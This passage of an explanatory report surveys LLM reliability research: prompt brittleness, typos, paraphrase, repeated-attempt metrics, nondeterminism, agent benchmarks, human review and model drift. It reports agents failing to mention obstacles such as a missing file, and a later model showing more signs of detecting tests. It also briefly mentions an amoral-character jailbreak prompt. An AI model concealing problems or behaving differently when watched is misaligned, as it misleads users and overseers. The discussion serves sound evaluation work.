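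The results do not fully support that conclusion. Chance explains part of the variation between versions, since a model with a true accuracy of 95% will vary by about 2 points from one set of 100 problems to the next. Some of the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, which would lower the score of a model that can reason but calculates badly. Schoolbook problems seldom include irrelevant facts, so a pupil might also subtract the small kiwis, and the study did not test any pupils.

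One reply to the last objection is that the researchers also showed models worked examples in which the extra fact made no difference, and this mostly didn't help. I think the kiwi problems are good evidence that the models of 2024 were easy to distract. But someone can be distracted while reasoning, so the problems are poor evidence about whether those models reasoned. GPT-4o passed the fairer test of whether it was relying on recall, which used new names and numbers.

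### Layout, added text and other languages since GPT-5

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the broadest recent comparison. It altered six multiple-choice tests in many ways and ran them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Alteration | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
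|---|---|---|---|
| Words (typos, missing words, odd spacing) | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | 0.8 | 1.9 | 21.6 |
| Added text (a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanation) | 4.8 | 1.6 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 5.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Sensitivity to layout has decreased the most. Stray characters around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point, compared with over 21 points for the small Llama model. Added text such as personas and emotional phrases still lowers GPT-5's score somewhat. But this text is easier to ignore than a misleading fact about kiwis, so the table does not show whether GPT-5 would still subtract the small kiwis.

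GPT-5's other losses probably overstate those of the product people used. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. Their typo setting is also severe, giving each word about a 50% chance of being damaged, which is more than most people would produce typing on a phone. They also ran each version only once and took the worst result of several, so some of the measured loss is due to chance.

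A grading model checked whether the alterations left the right answer unchanged. Only five of 2,400 altered questions failed, and the model's judgments mostly matched those of three human experts on a smaller sample.

Their summary measure is less helpful. It splits the variance in a model's results, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is the version of the prompt:

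Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard. The second is large when the model answers one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly. The second term's share of the total is the model's "brittleness", which is above about 25% for the commercial models and around half for most of the open ones.

Brittleness can mislead because an accurate model has little variance to divide. Suppose a model always gets 95% of questions right and gets the other 5% right in half of the versions. Its average accuracy is 97.5%, but its brittleness is 51%. Another model always gets 80% right, always gets 10% wrong and gets the remaining 10% right in half of the versions. It is inconsistent on twice as many questions, yet its brittleness is only 20%. A buyer should look instead at how many percentage points of accuracy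 each model loses.

OpenAI's models have improved a lot in languages other than English. On a machine-translated version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 78.5% in Swahili and 73.2% in Bengali. In 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning scored about 88% in Swahili and 89% in Bengali on professional translations, though only about 81% in Yoruba. The gains are approximate because the two tests used different translations. Translated exam questions are also much neater than the messages people write to a chatbot, and they don't test how well a model handles messages that mix two languages.

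### Typos

Sensitivity to typos has shrunk the least of ChatGPT's 2023 weaknesses. Shen and colleagues had a single example of a missing letter. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models more systematically. The researchers misspelled one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or by swapping two letters ("meltde"). The OpenAI models answered 100 questions from each of four test suites.

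| Model | No typos | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 lost 9 points to neighbouring-key typos without reasoning, about as many as GPT-4o, and nearly 15 with reasoning. Each figure comes from only 400 questions, and the difference between the two modes is barely larger than chance would produce. Zhu and colleagues' explanation, which may be right, is that a model reasoning at length carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. Romanou and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Opus 4.5. Three kinds of damage to words lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points when it didn't write out its reasoning and 2.4 points when it did.

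The cause is probably the way models break text into tokens. A familiar word is usually one or two tokens, but "expkains" breaks into fragments that rarely appear together in training data. In open models, Zhu and colleagues could inspect the attention weights, which control how much each token influences the others, and they found that the fragments received a disproportionately large share. Fillers such as "um" lengthen the prompt without breaking any words, and they did almost no harm.

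Cleaning up the text first did not reliably help. A spell-checker improved a small Llama model's accuracy on text with neighbouring-key typos but lowered its accuracy on text with swapped letters, because it sometimes replaced a misspelling with the wrong word. When the same model rewrote the text before answering, its accuracy on one set of yes/no questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it also changed parts of the passage that the questions were about.

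Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving the meaning, but in the mathematics problems some typos changed numbers. If a typo turns 15 apples into 51, a model that answers correctly for 51 is still marked wrong. In four open models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a typo changed a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Part of the measured weakness therefore comes from the altered questions, since no chatbot could recover the original number without asking. The rest is real, because GPT-5.4 also lost points on the yes/no questions and on choosing the right continuation of a story, where a single digit seldom decides the answer.

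### Paraphrase

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to reword factual questions so that other models answer them wrongly, without changing the meaning. They trained it against Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, and then tried the rewordings on other models, including GPT-5. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to check that the meaning had not changed.

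GPT-5 got 4.5% to 9.9% of these questions wrong after one rewording, depending on the question set and the size of the model that reworded them. It got 12% to 26% wrong in at least one of five rewordings. GPT-5 was much steadier than DeepSeek-V3, which got 23% to 46% wrong after one rewording in the same test. But a user who words a question badly can still get a wrong answer from GPT-5, even if it can answer the same question correctly when it is worded better.

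The reported results don't show how much of this comes from the wording, because they include no control in which GPT-5 answers the original question again. Suppose GPT-5 gets a certain question right 90% of the time, however the user words it. After one correct answer, it still has a 10% chance of failing on the next attempt and a 41% chance of failing at least once in the next five. The study also leaves out questions that GPT-5 got wrong at first and might have got right after rewording. Its figures are therefore an upper limit on the harm these rewordings did.

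### Wording in a coding task

In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write complete applications from short descriptions and tested the results. In a side experiment, they gave GPT-5.2 all 38 tasks in three wordings. It passed 41.8% of the tests with the original descriptions, 49.7% with clarified versions and 49.2% with paraphrases. They call the differences small in aggregate.

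The differences between wordings are small compared with the distance from 100%, which is what Pan and colleagues care about, but large compared with the differences between models. GPT-5.2 led GPT-5 by only 3.3 points. The paper's headline finding is that no model exceeded 45%, but GPT-5.2 would have done so with either of the other two wordings. The differences between wordings could be partly luck, since there were only 38 projects and they vary a lot in difficulty. Still, a ranking that gives every model the same single description may favor the model that the description happens to suit.

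Adding information to a prompt can often help more than polishing its wording. On one project, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the tests when the description left out the required names for the program's parts, and 67% when it included them. The lower score isn't a robustness failure, because nobody could have guessed the names.

### GPT-6

The GPT-6 models have had little public testing of this kind. The closest test is in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controls a robot from camera images. The researchers mirrored the images, removed all but one camera, or shifted each of the robot's movements by about 10 centimetres in a random direction. Astra still completed some tasks under every condition. The test was small, and the success rates do not show whether Astra adapted to the changes or just retried until something worked. It also did not test spelling errors. The October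 2026 version of *Brittlebench* still uses the original GPT-5, from August 2025, so people who use ChatGPT today cannot tell how much of the 9-point loss from damaged words applies to GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.2 Sol.

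## Repeated questions and long tasks

Two chatbots with 90% accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose chatbot A has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers any question, while chatbot B always fails on the same 10% of questions and never on the rest. If testers ask each question once, both chatbots score about 90%. Testers have to repeat the questions to tell them apart.

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If the model has a probability p of solving a given task, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

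pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the published score is the average over all tasks.

| Chatbot | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails at random) | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| B (always fails the same tenth) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A is the better product for a programmer who can run each answer and try again. It is also better for someone who can't check answers but will ask three times and take the majority answer, since at least two of the three will be right 97.2% of the time. Asking B again doesn't help and may mislead the user, because three identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

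B suits a company that sends the same kinds of request thousands of times. One round of testing identifies the tenth of requests that fail, and staff can handle those from then on. With A, passing a test is little evidence that the same request will succeed next time. B's drawback is that customers whose questions fall in the failing tenth will never get a right answer, however often they ask.

If someone asks four different, randomly selected questions once each, both have a 65.6% chance of getting all four right. Pass^k matters when the same request comes up repeatedly, so it covers only part of reliability as engineers define it.

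Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The usual estimate of pass^k for the task is then

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. A model that succeeds in five runs out of six gets C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so one slip in six costs it two thirds of the credit at k = 4. Its pass@4 is still 100%. Either number is meaningless without k, because pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

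### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark that applies pass^k to easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, began with elementary chatbot mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit. They sorted the skills involved, such as counting objects or obeying a formatting rule, and wrote new questions that each test one skill. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

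The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed question and three variants, which according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, much as the templates of GSM-Symbolic do. The team sampled each prompt six times, without a system prompt, web search or code. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 right answers. Combined with the standard estimate above, that rule gives

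family pass^4 = (1/136) Σ_f Π_i C(c_fi, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c_fi is the number of correct answers, out of six, to prompt i of family f. The product runs over the four prompts in a family and the sum over the 136 families. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore cuts the family's score to a third, and one wrong answer on each of two prompts cuts it to a ninth.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from several companies. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, with 92.4%, compared with 97.8% on single tries. Faisal reports 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon; 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2; and 18.6% for the weakest model. The top five all reached 100% on the more lenient family pass@4, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so consistently.

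Astra's drop from 97.8% to 92.4% is small for such a strict rule. If its errors had been spread evenly across all the prompts, it would have had about a 70% chance (0.978^16) of giving 16 right answers in a row. It did much better because its errors, about 72 in 3,264 answers, cluster in a few families. Astra is therefore closer to chatbot B than to chatbot A, except that it sometimes answers correctly even in those families.

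Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging positions, directions or paths and 23% from miscounting objects. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the 544 prompts contain images, so 58% of the exam could produce such errors. Per prompt, the models were therefore wrong at least about twice as often with an image as without one. Longer reasoning also helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which makes sense if the model has misread the picture before it starts to reason.

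The questions seem easy, which makes a low score look worse, but they are slightly harder for people than the exam's name suggests. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than Astra's single-try score. The raters did not have to answer 16 related questions in a row, and people who get bored or misread a sign would probably fail many families of questions too. The exam shows that good models are inconsistent on simple tasks, but it did not test whether people are more consistent.

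One objection is that Kelly and colleagues designed the exam to find faults. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they also wanted failures that would look absurd. Models will therefore probably answer a user's own easy questions incorrectly less often than these.

The filter is looser than it sounds, though, because each seed had 20 chances to produce an error. Even a question that all five models get wrong only 1% of the time had an 18% chance of getting in. The selection also can't explain the gap between the scores for single tries and whole families, since both come from the same prompts. It does distort the level of the scores and perhaps the ranking. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one, GPT-5.5, from OpenAI. If newer models share weaknesses with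 their predecessors, this selection would lower the scores of Gemini and Claude more than GPT's.

Google also competes with the companies it is grading, and it owns Kaggle, the site that hosts the leaderboard. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, points out that none of Google's models came first, which makes crude favouritism unlikely. But a company can also influence a ranking through its choice of skills, and 432 of the 544 prompts are private. This keeps them out of training data but also prevents rivals from checking the answer key. Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is nearly 12 points, more than chance would easily produce with 136 families, and it is easier to believe because it goes against Google's interest.

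The results apply to models without tools. In the app, ChatGPT can run code or zoom in on a picture, which might prevent some of these errors. Also, most ChatGPT users don't have Astra.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation in a model's answers, but not the part that comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model's token scores come from sums with thousands of terms. Graphics chips split those sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the batch, the group of requests the server processes together. A different batch can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

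Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in September 2025. They asked a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same. The new arithmetic was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

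With such a fix, researchers could reproduce each other's results, and developers could tell whether a change in an answer came from their own edit. But the fix would not correct wrong answers. A model that is 90% likely to answer a question correctly would always give the same reply to the same words, and if that reply were wrong, everyone who typed them would get it. Asking again and comparing answers, which works on chatbot A, would no longer help. Answers would still vary with changes in the wording, the search results or ChatGPT's memory.

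Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested the fix of removing randomness on three open models that operate a desktop computer by viewing the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Each model attempted every task three times. The share of tasks completed all three times rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Even with the fix, all three models completed noticeably more tasks on an average run than they did on every run, so identical instructions still led to different outcomes. The researchers suggest that a model without randomness adapts less well to small changes on the screen. That would explain the third model's decline but not the other two models' gains. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-5 because OpenAI's API locks that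 model's temperature at 1.

### Twenty steps at 99%

An agent that books a trip or prepares a spreadsheet has to get many steps right. The formula for a series of separate tasks also applies to these steps if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing twenty steps without error is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and a task with 69 steps is more likely to fail than succeed. To complete twenty steps 99% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

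*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes small errors as compounding over long tasks. The arithmetic is correct, but both its assumptions are doubtful.

Errors may not be independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other ninety-nine. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of the 82% expected if errors were independent. Steps may also get harder as the task goes on, because the agent has to keep track of more text. If ten steps at 99% precede ten at 97%, the agent completes only 67% of its tasks.

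Correcting mistakes matters even more. An agent that notices and corrects four in five of its mistakes cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.2% per step, and finishes twenty steps about 96% of the time. How many mistakes it can correct depends on the task. An agent gets an error message when a program won't run, but it gets no such warning when it emails the wrong client, and it can't take the email back. The 82% figure is therefore an illustration, and tests of whole tasks are needed to show how far real agents' success rates differ from it.

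Tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra released in June 2024, was an early test of this kind and introduced pass^k. The agent plays a customer-service worker for an online shop or an airline. It gets a rule book and tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. The grader compares the final database with the correct result.

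GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% (0.61^8) on all eight. This suggests that it could complete some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. An average success rate is a poor predictor of repeated success, and here it would have underestimated how often the agent succeeded on all eight attempts.

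Tau-bench's grading rule can also reward an agent for consistently doing nothing. In some airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. In a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o did. Its pass^8 would also be 38%, because it would get the same result on every attempt.

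### Agents on a desktop computer

The study of computer-use agents tests newer models and separates several causes of failure. Its tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary office software, browsers and system settings. GPT-5, run inside a control program called Agent S3, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. It failed every attempt on about 22% of tasks and succeeded in some attempts but not others on the remaining 42% or so.

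Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation of what went wrong | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
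| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's score by 12 points, about as much as plain retries did, so some of the agent's apparent unreliability comes from unclear requests. For example, if an instruction doesn't say where to save a file, an agent may choose a different location each time and only sometimes match what the grader expects. Some of the attempts graded as failures may therefore have been reasonable responses to a vague request.

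Customers would probably see a smaller gain. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the grading script to help write the clearer instructions, which therefore gave the agent information about what the grader would check. Real users seldom know in advance which details an agent will get wrong. The retries also depend on the grader, because something has to tell the agent that it failed. A user can point out a misplaced file, but a user who could spot every error in a financial model might not need the agent.

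The researchers also had the agents learn from earlier runs. After several attempts at a task, a model wrote a plan based on what had worked, and the agent followed it next time. GPT-5's share had been 57.6% with clear instructions, and two rounds of this raised it to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. The three smaller models had used the deterministic arithmetic and followed a fixed plan written before the first attempt. The plan raised one model's share from 16.6% to 21.9%, about where it had been before the arithmetic changed. It barely helped the second model and lowered the third's from 20.5% to 16.9%. Plans based on experience may work better, but the two tests used different models, and the researchers told the system which earlier runs had succeeded.

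### Real work and missing files

Much paid work lacks the checkable end state of an OSWorld task, and it can be mostly right but still unusable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

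Those averages are consistent with the complete lack of passes. A report can earn most of the marks and still have a wrong figure in its main chart, and a manager would then send it back. For a long task with one deliverable, whether the deliverable is usable matters more than the average mark.

Epoch reports that, on the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with those habits will correct few of its mistakes by checking its own work, however much time it has. The finding comes from one employer with demanding standards and an unusual line of business. Two Claude models did match a contractor on the analysis of a data centre, so less demanding employers might accept some of this work. But a tie on benchmarks was followed by a 17-point gap on actual assignments, which shows that leaderboards can mislead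 people choosing a model.

A person can still fix a problem that the agent didn't, provided the agent reports it. The GPT-6 models had improved at reporting problems when OpenAI gave them a broken search tool, but their successors partly regressed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, in two of the company's tests. On most of its other alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

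Suppose someone asks ChatGPT Work to add up twelve monthly sales reports, but the March report isn't in the folder. If the agent says so, the user loses a few minutes. If it adds up the other eleven and labels the result "annual sales", the error may end up in the budget. A test that grades only the final number would fail both responses, although the first is far safer for the user.

OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This helps Codex users but also shows how easily the behaviour varies with the software around the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, is less reassured by the similar scores elsewhere. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so a steady score would mean that the model's behaviour has worsened. The system card offers some support for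 this view, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested. If a model discloses more when it detects a test, users will see more omissions than OpenAI measured. Nobody has shown that this happened with the missing files.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

An agent that fails a fifth of the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to identify. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer who never makes a mistake checks some of them. If the agent's stated confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, the reviewer has to check only 15 cases to raise the total to 95. If the confidence is worthless and the reviewer checks cases at random, reaching 95 takes about 75 checks, which leaves little reason to use the agent.

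Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turned this into a test procedure. They work mostly at Scale AI, an American company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Their framework, READY, treats the agent and its reviewers as one system and looks for the cheapest rule for involving a person:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is the rule, for example "send every case with a confidence below 80% to a clinician", and C(π) is the average cost per case, including the reviewer's time. R(π) is the share of cases that the whole system gets right, and Y is the target. The tester chooses the rule on one set of cases, then checks it, unchanged, on cases that were not used to choose it. Otherwise, a rule could meet the target by chance because the tester had tried so many.

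Their case study uses audits of hospital records. The agent might have to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product the kidneys remove), the time of the scan and the later readings, then apply the clinical definition. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot tell", and states its confidence.

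Across 750 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the models to qualify at a target of 76%, however, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases (294) but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's (222). A hospital that chose by accuracy would have picked GPT-5.4, which takes up more of its clinicians' time. With sixteen systems taking part, such a pair was not hard to find, but even one shows that accuracy alone can't tell a buyer how much human review a system will need.

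With reviewers checking nearly two fifths of its cases, GPT-5.4 met a target of 76%, only 3.2 points above its unaided accuracy. If reviewers never erred, checking that many cases at random would raise accuracy to about 83%. Some of the shortfall arises because READY requires held-out results that support 76% with statistical confidence, so the true rate has to be higher than that. The rest presumably comes from reviewers' mistakes or from confidence ratings that select the wrong cases for review. The target is also low. An audit that is wrong in almost a quarter of cases might help a hospital look for patterns, but no doctor should base one patient's treatment on it.

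Human reviewers are a weak point in any such scheme. The volunteers in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted many wrong answers as correct, and a clinician who has approved thirty sound verdicts may not read the thirty-first closely. An agent that doesn't mention the missing file makes this worse, since neither the confidence score nor the report gives the reviewer a reason to check.

ChatGPT subscribers have to do their own routing, and the app doesn't give confidence scores for its answers. Asking the same question in two or three temporary chats is a crude substitute. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong and the question needs a proper source. The top models on Humanity's First Exam could solve every question family at least some of the time, so repetition would catch many of their errors on similar questions. Agreement proves much less, because a model that has learned a false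 fact will repeat it in every chat.

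## Updates, regressions and outages

Asking ChatGPT the same question in three chats tests it on only one day, and OpenAI may have changed it by the next month. Drift is a change over time in the behaviour of a service that keeps the same name, and a regression is an update that makes something worse. An update that makes answers shorter, for example, can be a regression for some users and an improvement for others.

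ChatGPT's score on a test can change between two dates for three reasons besides chance. OpenAI may have replaced the model without changing its name. It may have changed another part of the product, such as the system prompt or the router. Or the testers may have used different questions or a stricter grader. The best-known study of drift in ChatGPT set off an argument because people mistook a quirk of the test for a decline in the model.

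### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In spring 2023 many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on seven kinds of task, using the API with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. Snapshots don't change, so any difference too large to be chance had to come from the models.

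| Test | What the score counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Right answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | +26.6 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Right answers | 83.6% | 35.2% | +17.6 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% | +6.0 |
| Opinion polls (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | about +2 |
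| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% | about −9 |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code that passed as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | −20.0 |
| US medical licensing exam | Right answers | 86.6% | 82.4% | −0.8 |

Both models gained about 2 points on visual puzzles, the remaining task. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

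Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse, and the table supports this. GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction to GPT-4, and people don't agree on whether some changes are improvements. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions, which few people would call a regression. It also got better at resisting a popular trick prompt that tells the model to play an amoral character, answering 78% of the sensitive questions with that prompt in March and 31% in June.

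On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some may have gone from one wrong answer to another. If none did, about 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. A customer who had checked the March version's answers one by one would have had to recheck them.

### The reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to the first version of the study in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* begins by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for an existing model. They then regularly fine-tune the model, which is cheaper and affects which capabilities it displays. One should therefore expect behaviour to change a lot between versions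 and capability to change little.

The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime, and reported that its accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. A model could score 100% on this test by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "composite", without being able to identify primes in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The drop in accuracy therefore mostly reflected a change in GPT-4's default answer rather than a loss of ability. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way.

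They were also unimpressed by the March version's written working. To decide whether 19997 is prime, it listed every possible factor up to 139 and then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

Their last objection was to how the study graded code. The study counted a program as a failure if it did not run exactly as delivered. The June versions wrapped their code in formatting marks that display it neatly in a chat window but are not valid Python, and the study never checked whether the code inside was correct.

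Chen and colleagues later revised the study, and the table above gives the revised figures. With the marks removed, GPT-4 solved 52% of the programming problems in March and 70% in June. That gain is about as large as the margin of error for 50 problems, so it is unclear whether the June version was better at programming, but there is no sign that it was worse. But the prompt had asked for "the code only", so including the marks was still a failure to follow an instruction.

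The revised test of primes added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4 still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. A model that always says "prime" would score only 50% on this test, so the March result seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. However, they had removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. Calling a number composite if it ends in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise, would correctly classify all the primes and two thirds of the composites, or 84% overall. The match with GPT-4's score may be a coincidence, but the score is not evidence of much more skill than checking the last digit.

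The drop in accuracy at counting happy numbers is harder to explain away. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step, the March version got 83.6% right, and without that request it got 27.0%. The June version scored about the same either way (35.2% and 32.0%) because it ignored the request and gave a bare answer of about ten characters, without the working that had raised the March version's score. In their October talk *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. That is plausible, but the published results don't include a prompt that got the June version to count happy numbers well.

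Both sides agree that behaviour changed and that this could break customers' software. In one test, the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the word. A person would hardly notice, but a program looking for "[yes]" would stop working. Formatting also explains part of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% on the Wikipedia questions, since the March version had found some right answers but written them in a form that the surrounding software could not read. The developer and blogger Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse at all. But Willison (2023) also asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

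### A thousand questions a day

Comparing a model at two points in time can show that it changed, but not when. For *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to GPT-3.5 three times a day from March 5, 2023, and had 207 days of answers by the time of writing. They used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo rather than a fixed snapshot. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They scored each answer by the share of its words that also appeared in a reference answer.

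To decide whether two periods differed by more than chance, they calculated

Z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average daily score in a period, s is its standard deviation from day to day, and n is the number of days. If nothing has changed, Z lies between about −2 and 2 in 95% of comparisons.

| Period | Average score | Z, compared with the period before |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 to March 23 | 0.2816 | |
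| March 24 to May 9 | 0.2965 | 17.0 |
| May 10 to June 27 | 0.2960 | −1.0 |
| June 28 to August 14 | 0.2457 | −142 |
| August 15 to October 2 | 0.2457 | 0.2 |

The service changed overnight twice and was otherwise stable. OpenAI had announced that the alias would move to the June version on June 27, and the test dated that switch to within a day. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer is true, as the 2023 test of GPT-3.5 on legal questions showed, but it can still reveal a change in the service as long as it stays steady when the service does.

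Tu and colleagues also ran about 38,700 questions from 20 standard tasks every month. GPT-3.5 scored lower in September than in March on 16 of the 20 tasks, mostly by a few points. The largest decline was in reading comprehension, where the F1 score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April and 44% in September. These results don't support their claim, in the summary, that most capabilities improved over time.

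### One name, two months apart

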